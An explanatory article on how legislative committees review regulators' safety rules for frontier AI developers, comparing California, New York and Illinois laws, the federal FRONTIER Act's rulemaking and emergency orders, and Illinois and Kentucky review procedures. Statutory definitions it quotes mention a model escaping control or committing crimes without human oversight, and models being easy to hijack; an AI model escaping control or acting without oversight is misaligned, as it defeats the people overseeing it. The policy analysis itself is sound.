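# Legislative committee review of safety requirements for frontier AI developers

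## Why legislatures delegate AI safety rules and then want to check them

In legislative committee review of AI safety requirements, a standing committee of elected legislators examines the binding rules that a regulator writes for companies building the most powerful AI systems. Committees have long reviewed rules in other fields. Ballotpedia's *34 states require legislative review of all or some executive agency regulations* (2026) counts 41 American states that permit or require legislative committees to review agency rules, on subjects as ordinary as food safety and hunting. Legislation on frontier AI is more recent. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws enacted by California, New York and Illinois. Any assessment of committee review has to consider both whether a committee has the legal power to stop a rule and whether its members can tell a good rule from a bad one,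 because a committee can easily have that power without that ability.

### Frontier models and what a safety requirement asks

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at the leading edge of capability. Lawmakers need a more precise definition, so several US laws set a threshold for the computing power used in training. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting both the original training run and later fine-tuning.

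A typical safety requirement is that a developer write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework and report serious incidents to the government. The framework documents the developer's protocols for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk from its models. California's legislators defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

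These duties raise technical questions that a statute can answer only loosely, such as how capable a model must be before it becomes dangerous and who is competent to audit its developer. Even a precise threshold goes out of date. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that more efficient training methods could produce riskier models below the 10^26 threshold. It also noted that the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek at the time fell below it, although US government testers had found them far easier to hijack than American rivals.

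### From statute to rule

Suppose a legislature wants outsiders to audit frontier developers but does not want to work out the detailed qualifications for auditors itself. It passes a parent statute, which gives a regulator the power to set them. The regulator drafts a delegated rule, which might require a lead auditor to have experience testing AI models and own no shares in the company being audited. It publishes the draft, takes comments from companies, researchers and the public, revises the text and adopts it. Developers must then obey the rule as they would the statute. A company that thinks the regulator went beyond the parent statute can challenge the rule in court.

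Legislatures can review a rule before or after an agency adopts it. *Standing Committee Review of Administrative Rules* (Grosz 2024) describes the process in Wisconsin. The agency first prepares a statement of the rule's scope, a draft and an analysis of its economic impact. Legislative staff, standing committees in each house and a joint committee for rules then examine the proposal. Most American legislative vetoes apply only to rules that have not yet taken effect. Seifter and Clinger (2023) surveyed all 50 states in *Unpacking State Legislative Vetoes* and found eight where legislators can also act against rules already in force.

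### What legislators gain and lose by delegating

The standard explanation for delegation is that agencies have expertise legislators lack. *Delegation to Nonexperts*, a law review article, gives the examples of drinking water and prescription drugs. People want both to be safe, but nobody expects legislators to spend years studying water chemistry and pharmacology before they vote. In *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, the political scientists Epstein and O'Halloran (1999) compare the choice to a firm's decision whether to make a component or buy it. Congress can write the details itself, which takes time and knowledge, or leave them to an agency and give up some control. An agency can also adjust a rule as conditions change, without waiting for a new act. In the Clean Air Act of 1970, Congress required industries to use the "best available control technology" and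 left the Environmental Protection Agency to decide what "best" meant, as Epstein and O'Halloran recount in *Delegating Powers* (1999).

Their example of a subject that legislators gladly delegate is airline safety. Regulating it requires technical knowledge, and politicians get little credit when planes land safely but much blame when one crashes. Legislators and the executive also want much the same thing, fewer accidents at a bearable cost, and failures are easy to see. Frontier AI is similar in its technical demands and its uneven credit and blame, but politicians disagree about how far to regulate it at all, and a poor safety framework may go unnoticed until a model does harm.

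Epstein and O'Halloran tested their account by scoring 257 major federal laws from 1947 to 1992 for the discretion each gave the executive. The score was d = r(1 − k/14), where r is the share of a law's major provisions that delegate authority and k is how many of 14 kinds of constraint (deadlines, reports, public hearings, appeals and the like) Congress attached. A law that delegated everything without conditions would score 1. The average was 0.18. Discretion rose with the complexity of the subject, and it fell by about four percentage points when different parties controlled Congress and the presidency. The measures of complexity are rough, since one of them counts committee hearings, and committees also hold hearings on matters that are contentious but not complex. Still, the pattern is that legislators delegate but keep some control over the result. For example, 13% of the laws gave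 Congress a veto over the agency's regulations.

Legislators' lack of expertise does not fully explain why they delegate, because Congress could hire more experts of its own. In *Delegating for Trust*, Stiglitz treats its failure to do so as a puzzle. Part of his answer is that the procedures agencies must follow make their decisions more credible.

Legislators who delegate give up some control over choices for which voters may hold them responsible. Epstein and O'Halloran use a simple model to explain this loss of control, which political scientists call bureaucratic drift. The House, the Senate and the president agree on a policy and enact it. The agency in charge prefers a different policy and moves toward it when it writes the rules. To undo the change by statute, all three must agree again. If any one of them prefers the agency's version, it can refuse, and that version stands even though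 the three never agreed to it.

One remedy is to delegate less. While SB 53 was still a bill, California's legislators removed a provision that would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covers, according to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A state department now sends the Legislature yearly recommendations instead, and changing which developers are covered takes a new statute. This keeps the decision with elected members but gives up the speed that makes delegation attractive. A compromise is to let the regulator write the rules and give a legislative committee power over them, so that a few legislators can hold up a rule without the majorities that a statute needs.

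### Comment, delay, block or approve

Reviewing committees' powers vary widely in strength. The weakest is the power to comment, which leaves the regulator free to proceed. Seifter and Clinger place eight states in this category and report that nonbinding comments have had some effect on agencies. In some other states, an objection cannot permanently stop a rule, but it may require the agency or the governor to respond before the rule can proceed, or require the agency to prove in any later lawsuit that the rule is lawful.

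Fifteen states have a delay power, which lets legislators postpone a rule for a fixed time, usually so that the full legislature can consider a bill against it. The longest permitted delay ranges from 21 days in some states to the end of the next legislative session in others, which can be more than a year away. Iowa's committee can delay a rule for 70 days or until the next session ends, according to Anderson and Poynor's *A Constitutional and Empirical Analysis of Iowa's Administrative Rules Review Committee Procedure* (2015). If a committee may repeat a delay, it can effectively block the rule. According to the State Democracy Research Initiative's *Evers v. Marklein II* (2024), a ten-member committee in Wisconsin kept a ban on conversion therapy from operating for a total of more than three years.

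A committee veto is even stronger, since it lets a committee block a rule on its own authority, without a new statute. Seifter and Clinger found this power in eight states, while seven others required a vote of both chambers to reject a rule. Their count predates a July 2025 decision in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court held such vetoes unconstitutional. The three states with frontier AI laws differ widely in their legislatures' power over rules. California's legislature has no formal procedure for reviewing them, New York's can only advise, and in Illinois a joint committee can block them.

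The most demanding arrangement is positive approval, under which a rule has no effect until legislators vote for it. Usually the whole legislature votes and the committee advises, but a committee can block a rule by never taking it up. In 2021 Florida's agriculture department proposed to ban foam packaging in grocery and convenience stores. The estimated cost exceeded $1 million over five years, so state law required the legislature to ratify the rule. No committee heard the proposal, and it failed without a vote.

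The Florida packaging rule failed because the legislature did nothing. Congress once chose the opposite default for a decision its members dreaded. In 1988 it created a commission to list military bases for closure, and the list would take effect unless both chambers passed a resolution of disapproval within 45 working days. The president could veto that resolution. According to Epstein and O'Halloran, the commission named 86 bases to close and 54 to realign, the House overwhelmingly defeated a motion to disapprove, and the closures went ahead. A legislature that gives a committee power over AI rules also has to decide whether a rule stands or fails when the legislature does nothing.

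### How rule review differs from hearings, investigations and bills

Committees do many things about AI besides reviewing rules. In May 2025, California's Assembly held an informational hearing on frontier models. The background paper for the hearing, the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), described the risks as "speculative and remote" for the moment but possibly catastrophic, and raised the question of how the Legislature should weigh them. Members could learn from the hearing, but they had no rule to accept or reject.

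An investigation examines conduct, often using subpoenas to compel documents and testimony. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee chairs promised to investigate AI companies after Democrats won both chambers of Congress that month. A bill creates or changes the parent statute and normally needs the approval of both chambers and the signature of a president or governor. Rule review, by contrast, starts from an existing statute. The committee reviews a particular text from a regulator, often by a deadline, and has whatever power over that text the law has given it.

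### Elected consent and its critics

The first argument for giving a committee real power is accountability. David Schoenbrod, a legal scholar whom Epstein and O'Halloran quote and dispute, wrote that delegation "severs the link between the legislator's vote and the law". On this view, rules that decide who may build powerful AI, and on what terms, need the consent of people whom voters can remove. For example, a draft federal bill from the AI company Anthropic would let the Department of Commerce ask a judge to halt a model that posed a near-term risk of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in damage, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.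 The demand for committee power also fits a wider movement, described by Martin and Huefner (2024), to shift authority from the executive to legislatures at both state and federal level.

The argument is most persuasive for the parts of a rule that settle a conflict of interests, such as whether a small company should carry the same duties as a large one. Any legislator can make that choice and defend it to voters. But legislators have no special ability to judge whether 10^26 operations is a good marker of danger, which is a question of fact. A coverage threshold involves both questions, so it is hard to give legislators the political choice while leaving the technical one to the regulator.

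Opponents of the committee veto reply that a committee is not the legislature. In the Wisconsin case, legal scholars working with the State Democracy Research Initiative argued that an unrepresentative group of ten was making binding policy for the state. In three states as few as four legislators can exercise a veto, according to Seifter and Clinger, and most states give the job to specialists in rulemaking procedure rather than to committees that know the subject. Congress seems to have had similar doubts about its own committees. The 257 federal laws gave agencies more discretion when they came from committees whose majority-party members were politically further from the rest of their party.

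The other objection is about lobbying. Legislators who cannot judge a rule tend to wait for complaints from the groups it affects, a habit political scientists call "fire alarm" oversight. This takes little effort, and it works tolerably when the people who complain have a range of interests and similar access to the facts. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that in frontier AI the companies subject to the rules hold much of the relevant expertise. The best-informed complaints are therefore likely to come from those companies. Epstein and O'Halloran warned that limits on delegation would strengthen both committees and interest groups. They cited the Smoot-Hawley tariff of 1930, for which Congress set the rates in detail and the industries largely supplied the numbers.

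Their warning was about forcing Congress to write the details itself, so it applies only in part to a committee that reviews a finished rule. Industry can capture regulators too, and a committee may sometimes catch a rule that a regulator wrote to favor a company. But a regulator normally has to publish its draft, take comments from all sides and defend the result in court, whereas seven states put no limit on the grounds for a legislative veto. A company that fails to persuade the regulator can try again with the committee, where a few votes may be enough.

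## Which frontier AI requirements a committee could review

A reviewing committee can act only on what a regulator adopts as a rule, so its influence over AI safety requirements depends on how much of each law the legislature left to rulemaking. The three states with frontier AI laws left little, because their statutes set the coverage threshold and tell developers to write their own safety frameworks. Regulators therefore have a modest role. None of the three laws contains its own committee veto, so a committee has only the powers in its state's general rulemaking law. The leading federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have the Department of Commerce write many more rules but would not give any committee the power to block them.

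Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, calls the three state laws "substantially harmonized" and argues that together they set a national standard in practice, since developers offer the same models everywhere. All three use the 10^26 threshold and reserve their heaviest duties, including the framework, for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Developers must report critical safety incidents, including thefts of model weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that lead to injury. The laws differ mainly in what they let the regulator add.

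### California: recommendations instead of rules

SB 53 leaves changes to its important definitions to the Legislature. Each year, starting by January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must assess whether the definitions of "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" still fit the technology and send its recommendations to the Legislature. These recommendations have no legal effect, and the ordinary policy committees would handle any resulting bill.

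The law gives the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, one narrow power to make rules. The office may designate by regulation a federal law or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as California's. A developer can then comply with California's standards by meeting the federal ones. Even that regulation would not go through formal legislative review. The office also sends legislators a yearly summary of incidents.

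### New York: broad rules and named committee chairs

New York's regulator has the most freedom of the three. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, and section 1429 lets the office adopt any rules needed to carry out the law. The same section allows it to consider reporting and publication duties that the legislature did not list. For example, it could require developers to provide more information after an incident or to send the office their frameworks. Such a rule could be costly and involve trade secrets, so a company might well ask a legislator to oppose it.

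The RAISE Act also requires the office to send a yearly report, beginning on January 1, 2028, to the governor, the majority and minority leaders of both houses, and the chairs and ranking members (the senior members from the minority party) of the Senate Committee on Internet and Technology and the Assembly Committee on Science and Technology. The report covers incidents in anonymous form, relevant developments and any changes to the law that the office recommends. It does not have to include draft rules, and its recipients gain no power over them. The law takes effect a year before the first report is due, so the office could adopt important rules before these legislators receive a report. New York's advisory review of rules would still apply.

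### Illinois: a strong committee with little to review

Illinois has a joint legislative committee that can block agency rules, but the state's frontier AI law, SB 315, does not authorize the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security to make any. Under the enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the agency sets up a system for incident reports, prescribes a disclosure form, collects fees and posts guidance on its website. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, and Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill, according to the Daily Herald.

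Another statute may still give the agency a general power to make rules, and the joint committee could argue that an instruction to every developer is a rule, whatever the agency calls it. Even so, the joint committee, which has the strongest powers of the committees in the three states, may have few or no AI rules to use them on.

The form of a decision matters when a state lets developers follow federal law in place of its own. New York's office must adopt a regulation to let developers follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of the state's. The Illinois agency makes a similar decision by posting a designation on its website. The Illinois designation also has a wider effect, because SB 315 treats a developer that meets the designated federal requirements as complying with the whole Act, including its framework and audit duties. To be designated, the federal law must have incident-reporting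 and independent audit requirements that are "substantially equivalent" to the state's, or stricter. The agency must judge what is substantially equivalent, and it can do so without proposing a rule.

From January 1, 2029, the Illinois emergency agency must send the General Assembly a yearly report, and either the agency or the attorney general may forward individual incident reports to legislators. SB 3312, a separate bill with the same title, would have come closer to California's approach. According to its synopsis in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a state technology department would have reviewed the law's definitions and standards and recommended updates. SB 315 only invites the emergency agency to recommend changes in its yearly report.

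### The rules that the FRONTIER Act would require

Federal legislators have proposed delegating much more. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026, with five original cosponsors, including Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would give most rulemaking to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

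The bill divides developers by size. A large developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It must publish a framework and hire an outside auditor to check that it follows the framework. A very large developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. It must also hire an independent verification organization, a government-licensed private body, to judge whether its framework and safeguards are good enough.

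Section 3 requires the Under Secretary to make rules by the usual federal procedure of notice and public comment. Three sets of rules are due within 180 days of enactment:

- Minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks, which the Under Secretary must review at least once a year.
- Rules for licensing and overseeing verification organizations, including their funding, conflicts of interest and minimum requirements for assessments.
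- Criteria for deciding when a change to a model is substantial enough to require a new public report, and when a change to a framework is large enough to require a published justification.

If a committee delayed the minimum requirements, developers would still have to publish their frameworks a year after enactment, working from the statute's general list of topics. A long delay to the licensing rules would postpone independent verification, because very large developers need not hire a verifier until a year after the first suitable organization receives a license.

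The Under Secretary may also issue regulations that raise, but not lower, the computing, revenue and spending thresholds for coverage. The Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years and publish the reasons for raising them or leaving them unchanged. An increase takes effect no earlier than 180 days after the final rule is published.

This one-way power fits poorly with the bill's own criteria. The FRONTIER Act directs the Under Secretary to set thresholds that cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and no others, taking account of advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency. Greater efficiency is a reason to lower the computing threshold, but the Under Secretary could not lower it and would have to ask Congress to do so.

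All of these would be delegated rules that Congress could try to cancel under the Congressional Review Act, its general procedure for disapproving agency rules. The bill adds no committee power, but it provides for reports, including a yearly one to Congress on safety incidents, starting in January 2028. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would also report each year to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee on the market for verifiers and their independence from the AI industry. The Office's reports would give legislators evidence on a question they can judge without knowing how to test a model.

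| Law | Fixed in statute | Left to rules | Left to developers and auditors | Reports to legislators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 10^26 threshold, revenue test, topics for frameworks | Which federal reporting standards can replace the state's | Contents of frameworks, including risk thresholds | Yearly recommendations on definitions and summaries of incidents, to the Legislature |
| New York RAISE Act | The same | Implementation, extra reporting duties, federal reporting standards | Contents of frameworks | Yearly from 2028, to legislative leaders and senior members of two committees |
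| Illinois SB 315 | The same, plus a yearly outside audit | Nothing expressly; the agency uses its website and forms | Contents of frameworks, audit methods | Yearly from 2029, to the General Assembly |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Starting thresholds, topics for frameworks, audits and verification | Minimum framework requirements, licensing of verifiers, criteria for modifications, higher thresholds | Risk thresholds, audit and verification methods | Incidents, to Congress; the market for verifiers, to two committees; emergency orders, to four |

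### Where the federal bill stands

The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Obernolte said he hoped the bill would get a hearing when the House returned in November (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). It is unclear whether that hearing took place. Accounts of the bill from late November and December 1 describe a rewrite but don't mention a hearing.

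Trahan is leading the rewrite. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that she released a section-by-section outline on November 19 but had not yet published the text of a new bill. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. Her version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

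A bill that has not become law lapses when a Congress ends. The 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so supporters have little time to pass the bill before they would have to introduce it again. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) notes that President Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry. Crowell & Moring expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

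The rewrite would change how much state committees have left to review. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. New York's office would then have little left to make rules about, and review would shift to Congress. Trahan's outline would displace only state laws that protect the public less than the federal law does, so state and federal legislators could both have rules to review.

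Supporters of a single national law argue that companies need consistent requirements. At a December event described in Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026), the head of a technology trade association warned that conflicting state rules would burden small businesses most. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, replied that even a three-year ban on state rules would be too long for such a fast-moving technology. An earlier draft of the federal legislation had a three-year limit, but the preemption section of the introduced bill has no end date. Fiefia withdrew a state bill on safety protocols and incident reports earlier in 2026 and plans to bring it back.

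### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act's most drastic power is in Section 8, which would let the Secretary of Commerce, without making a rule, suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

The process begins with a provisional order, which the Secretary can issue after a preliminary determination of danger. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too immediate. The order lasts no more than 45 days. The developer can ask for a hearing within the first 10 days, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide.

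To continue the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order while the provisional one is still in force, with a written finding that gives the facts and reasons. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding for each renewal, and the bill does not limit the number of renewals. A company that disobeys faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a person who willfully breaks an order can go to prison for up to 10 years.

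Within three days of issuing or renewing an order, the Secretary must send copies to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the Judiciary Committee of each chamber. The committees also receive the basis for the order and any technical assessment the department has prepared, with a classified annex if necessary. The Secretary must notify them within seven days of an order ending and report at least twice a year on the use of the power. The committees can hold hearings and question the Secretary, but they cannot suspend, shorten or cancel an order.

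A developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which could set the order aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Until a final order exists, courts could review a provisional order only on a constitutional claim. Anthropic's draft bill would instead leave the decision to a judge from the start.

There is a good case for keeping committees out of the first decision, because a committee might need days to meet while a dangerous model remained in use, and the company would have a strong incentive to find a few friendly members. The case is weaker at renewal, when an order could have been in force for as long as 135 days and members would have had time to study the evidence. A Secretary who answers to the president could also keep one company's main product off the market indefinitely, as long as each new finding survived in court. Congress could require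 its own approval for renewals after a certain point, though only in a form that the courts accept.

A rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, also combines rules and orders. Broadband Breakfast reports that the Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days after enactment to write rules requiring companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems. After an incident, the department could order a slowdown or shutdown. Legislators could review the general rule about shutdown equipment and procedures, but shutting down a particular system would take an order to one company rather than a rule.

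### Frameworks, audits and other texts outside rule review

Emergency orders would be rare, so the most important text outside committee review is usually the developer's own framework. The developer decides which dangerous capabilities to test for, what results would count as too risky and what precautions to take, and the law makes those choices binding. In New York and Illinois, a large developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one.

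The developer can also change the framework. If a company decides that a model may give somewhat more help with biology before extra safeguards apply, the New York and Illinois laws require it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. No regulator has adopted a rule, so a committee has none to examine. The federal minimum requirements would give committees something to review, but each developer would still choose its own thresholds above that minimum.

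A committee would similarly be unable to review auditors' methods. SB 315 requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but does not set them out, so much of what an audit involves will depend on professional bodies and the auditors themselves. The state laws also require developers to explain how they incorporate national, international and industry standards into their frameworks. When a private body revises one of those standards, developers may change their practices without any action by a regulator or legislator.

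The FRONTIER Act would give the government more control over verifiers, but mostly through decisions on individual license applications. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary decides whether they are adequate. A committee could review the general licensing rules but not the approval of a particular verifier's methods, because granting a license is a decision about one applicant.

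The verifier must then judge whether a developer has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Part of that judgment is technical, such as how likely a safeguard is to fail. But deciding how much benefit justifies a given chance of mass death is a political choice, and the bill leaves it to a private organization whose public reports may contain redactions. The argument from elected consent is strongest for this kind of choice, but a committee that reviews rules could review it only if the Under Secretary wrote a rule on how to weigh benefits against catastrophic risk.

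Guidance can also matter a good deal. The bill refers to methods that the Secretary may publish for judging whether a risk is imminent, and the Secretary must apply any such methods before making the finding behind a final order. The bill does not expressly require the Secretary to adopt those methods as regulations, but it does require reports to the four committees on any changes. Voluntary agreements have even less connection to rule review, because legislators can ask whether companies are keeping their promises but have no rule to reject. According to AP, Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed an accord in September that relies largely on voluntary steps such as internal and external safety audits.

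### Who could change the 10^26 threshold

For example, suppose testers find that a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, half the current computing threshold, can give expert-level help with a biological weapon. Officials want to lower the threshold to 10^25 so that the law covers the model.

In California, the Department of Technology could recommend the change, but the Legislature would have to pass a bill. New York's new office could recommend it in a yearly report from 2028, and Illinois's emergency agency could do so from 2029. Legislators in any of these states could also introduce a bill without waiting for a recommendation. A committee could refuse to advance the bill, as it can with any bill, and the governor could veto it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could not lower the threshold, so the change would need an act of Congress. The European Commission can amend the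 European Union's threshold itself.

New York's office might still affect coverage in a smaller way. The RAISE Act counts the computing a developer uses for "material modifications" to an earlier model. A rule explaining which modifications are material could put some models above the statute's computing threshold without changing the threshold itself. That rule would go through the state's advisory review, and a company that thought it went too far could sue.

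If ordinary models routinely exceeded 10^26 operations and officials wanted to raise the threshold to 10^27, the three states would again need new statutes. But the Under Secretary could make the change by regulation under the FRONTIER Act. Anyone could comment on the draft, and opponents could challenge the final rule in court. Congress could pass a disapproval resolution, which the president could veto. No committee could stop the rule, although the 180-day wait would give members time to hold a hearing and seek votes for a resolution.

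The only change the federal regulator could make alone would therefore free some developers from their duties. If Congress could delay that rule, the lower threshold would stay in force for longer and keep more developers under the law. Delaying the minimum requirements for frameworks would instead give developers longer before they had to meet them.

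## How state committees in the United States delay or block rules

Whether a committee can stop a rule depends on when the agency must submit it, on what grounds members may object, how many votes they need and what happens if they do nothing. Illinois deserves the closest look because it has both a frontier AI law and a committee that can block rules, the Joint Committee on Administrative Rules (JCAR). The General Assembly created the committee in 1977 to make sure that agencies implement its laws properly, according to the *2019 JCAR Annual Report*. The committee's 12 members are split equally between the two chambers and between the two main parties.

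### Notice and papers in Illinois

An Illinois agency starts by publishing its proposal in the *Illinois Register*, the state's official rulemaking journal. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0560*, which took effect on July 10, 2026, the agency must give the public at least 45 days' notice and accept comments from anyone. It must also publish the text, cite the statute that authorizes the rule, describe the issues and explain what small businesses would have to do to comply.

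The agency must also identify any published study it used. If the agency or its contractor carried out the study, members of the public can ask for the underlying data, unless the state's freedom of information law protects it. This exception could prevent outsiders from checking much of the evidence behind a rule on frontier models, because SB 315 exempts incident reports, developers' assessments of risk from internal use and unredacted audit reports from public disclosure.

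The governor, the joint committee, 25 interested people, or an association representing at least 100, among others, can require a public hearing if they ask within 14 days of publication. The committee also has 30 days from publication to request an analysis of the rule's economic and budgetary effects.

An Illinois rule on AI reached this first stage in 2026. The state's Department of Human Rights proposed requiring employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and firing. The proposal was published on May 15, and the comment period was due to end on June 29, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois' Proposed Notice Rules for Complying with Workplace AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026). On June 2, before the proposal reached the joint committee, the department withdrew and postponed it. The department said it needed to work with other state agencies, according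 to the National Law Review's *Illinois Postpones Proposed Regulations on AI in Employment* (2026).

After the first notice period, an agency that wants to go ahead sends the committee a second notice. The notice contains any changes to the text, a summary of the issues small businesses raised, the agency's reasons for rejecting their alternatives, and the economic analysis if the committee asked for one. The committee refuses incomplete notices, so the second notice period starts only when the notice is complete.

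The committee then has 45 days to review the rule. It can extend the period by up to 45 days if the agency agrees, and since July 2026 the two can agree on a second extension of the same length, so review can last up to 135 days. An agency can refuse an extension, but members who feel rushed may then vote against the rule, so many agencies will probably agree.

The agency must adopt and file the rule within a year of first publishing it, or start again. The year does not include a second extension or any time when the committee has blocked the rule.

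### Objections and prohibitions

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Responsibilities of the Joint Committee with respect to proposed rules*, the committee must check whether the rule is within the agency's statutory authority, is in proper form and gave the public adequate notice of its purpose and effect. Members may also consider whether the agency looked at alternatives and whether the rule minimizes the cost to small businesses. A legislator with good legal staff can judge most of this without knowing how to test an AI model, but a rule could pass all these checks and still do little for safety.

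If the committee finds a problem, it can issue an objection. The agency then has 90 days to modify the rule, withdraw it or refuse to do either. If the agency doesn't respond in time, the law treats the rule as withdrawn. If it refuses, it must publish a notice of its refusal, and it can then file the rule and put it into effect. The committee can respond by having a bill drafted and introduced, which would need to pass like any other.

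A prohibition is much stronger. The Illinois General Assembly's *Other action by the Joint Committee* allows members to stop all or part of a proposed rule if it is objectionable on one of the usual grounds and would also be a "serious threat to the public interest, safety, or welfare". The statute lets the committee itself decide whether a rule poses a serious threat. Three-fifths of the appointed members, or eight of 12, must vote in favor, so an absence has the same effect as a no vote. Because the parties have equal numbers, neither can impose a prohibition alone.

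The Secretary of State may not accept a prohibited rule for filing, so it cannot take effect. Within 180 days, a majority of the committee's appointed members can withdraw the prohibition, or both chambers of the General Assembly can lift it by joint resolution. If neither happens, the rule fails. During that period the agency can offer changes to satisfy the committee, but it must then go through a new second notice period.

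Because the committee can prohibit part of a rule, it can change policy as well as block it. For example, if a rule required auditors both to have experience with frontier models and to disclose their other clients, eight members could remove the experience requirement and let the rest take effect, leaving a rule that neither the agency nor the full legislature had chosen.

### A rule on auditor qualifications, day by day

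SB 315, as enacted by the Illinois General Assembly, already requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. But the law does not specify how much experience is enough or require the lead auditor to have any.

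Suppose the General Assembly amends SB 315 to let the emergency agency fill this gap. The agency proposes to require every lead auditor to have spent at least two years testing frontier models. It publishes the proposal on day 0, and anyone who wants to force a public hearing has until day 14 to ask. Comments close on day 45. The agency spends 15 days answering them and sends the committee a complete second notice on day 60. The table shows what could happen next, assuming the agency files the rule the day after it is first allowed to and the rule takes effect on filing.

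| What the committee does | What follows | When the rule takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Certifies on day 95 that it has no objection | The agency can file at once | Day 96 |
| Does nothing | The review period ends on day 105 | Day 106 |
| Agrees with the agency on two full extensions, then does nothing | The review period ends on day 195 | Day 196 |
| Objects on day 100 | The agency refuses to change the rule on day 110 | Day 111 |
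| Objects on day 100 | The agency does not respond by day 190 | Never |
| Prohibits the rule on day 100 | A majority of the committee withdraws the prohibition on day 250 | Day 251 |
| Prohibits the rule on day 100 | Neither the committee nor the General Assembly lifts the block by day 280 | Never |

An agency that defies an ordinary objection loses little time. In this example, the rule takes effect five days later than if the committee had done nothing, and earlier than if the agency had agreed to the extensions. The objection still matters to an agency that expects to deal with the same legislators on its next rule or budget.

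If the committee permanently prohibited the rule, frontier developers would still need an annual audit, but only the statute's looser test of competence would apply. A company that wanted a cheaper or friendlier auditor would therefore have good reason to seek eight votes on the committee. It would have to persuade members that strict qualifications are a serious threat to the public, and it could argue that so few people have the necessary experience that audits would become impossible. Because this labor market is small and technical, members would depend on the agency, the companies and the auditors to tell them whether that was true.

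### Kentucky: a finding that the governor can override

Kentucky's Administrative Regulation Review Subcommittee meets monthly and can find a rule "deficient". The Kentucky Legislature's *Duties of subcommittee* lists 13 grounds for doing so. Some are legal, such as a lack of statutory authority, and others concern policy. For example, a rule may be deficient if it appears to place an unreasonable burden on small business, or to be stricter than a federal mandate without reasonable justification. The last ground covers a rule that "appears to be deficient in any other manner", so members can object for almost any reason.

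This breadth gives Kentucky's legislators more room than their counterparts in Illinois to debate whether a rule is wise. The subcommittee can also order an agency to appear, answer questions and supply data, and either co-chair can issue the order on its behalf. If the agency doesn't make a good-faith effort to answer, members can find its rule deficient for that reason alone.

The rule then goes to a second committee, the one that handles its subject, which has 90 days to hold a meeting, according to the Kentucky Legislature's *Review by Administrative Regulation Review Subcommittee*. This partly answers the complaint that reviewing committees know procedure but not the field. An AI rule might go to members who already work on technology, although they might know nothing about model testing. A majority of this committee's whole membership must agree to find a rule deficient, and when the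 legislature is in session, the House and Senate committees must both agree.

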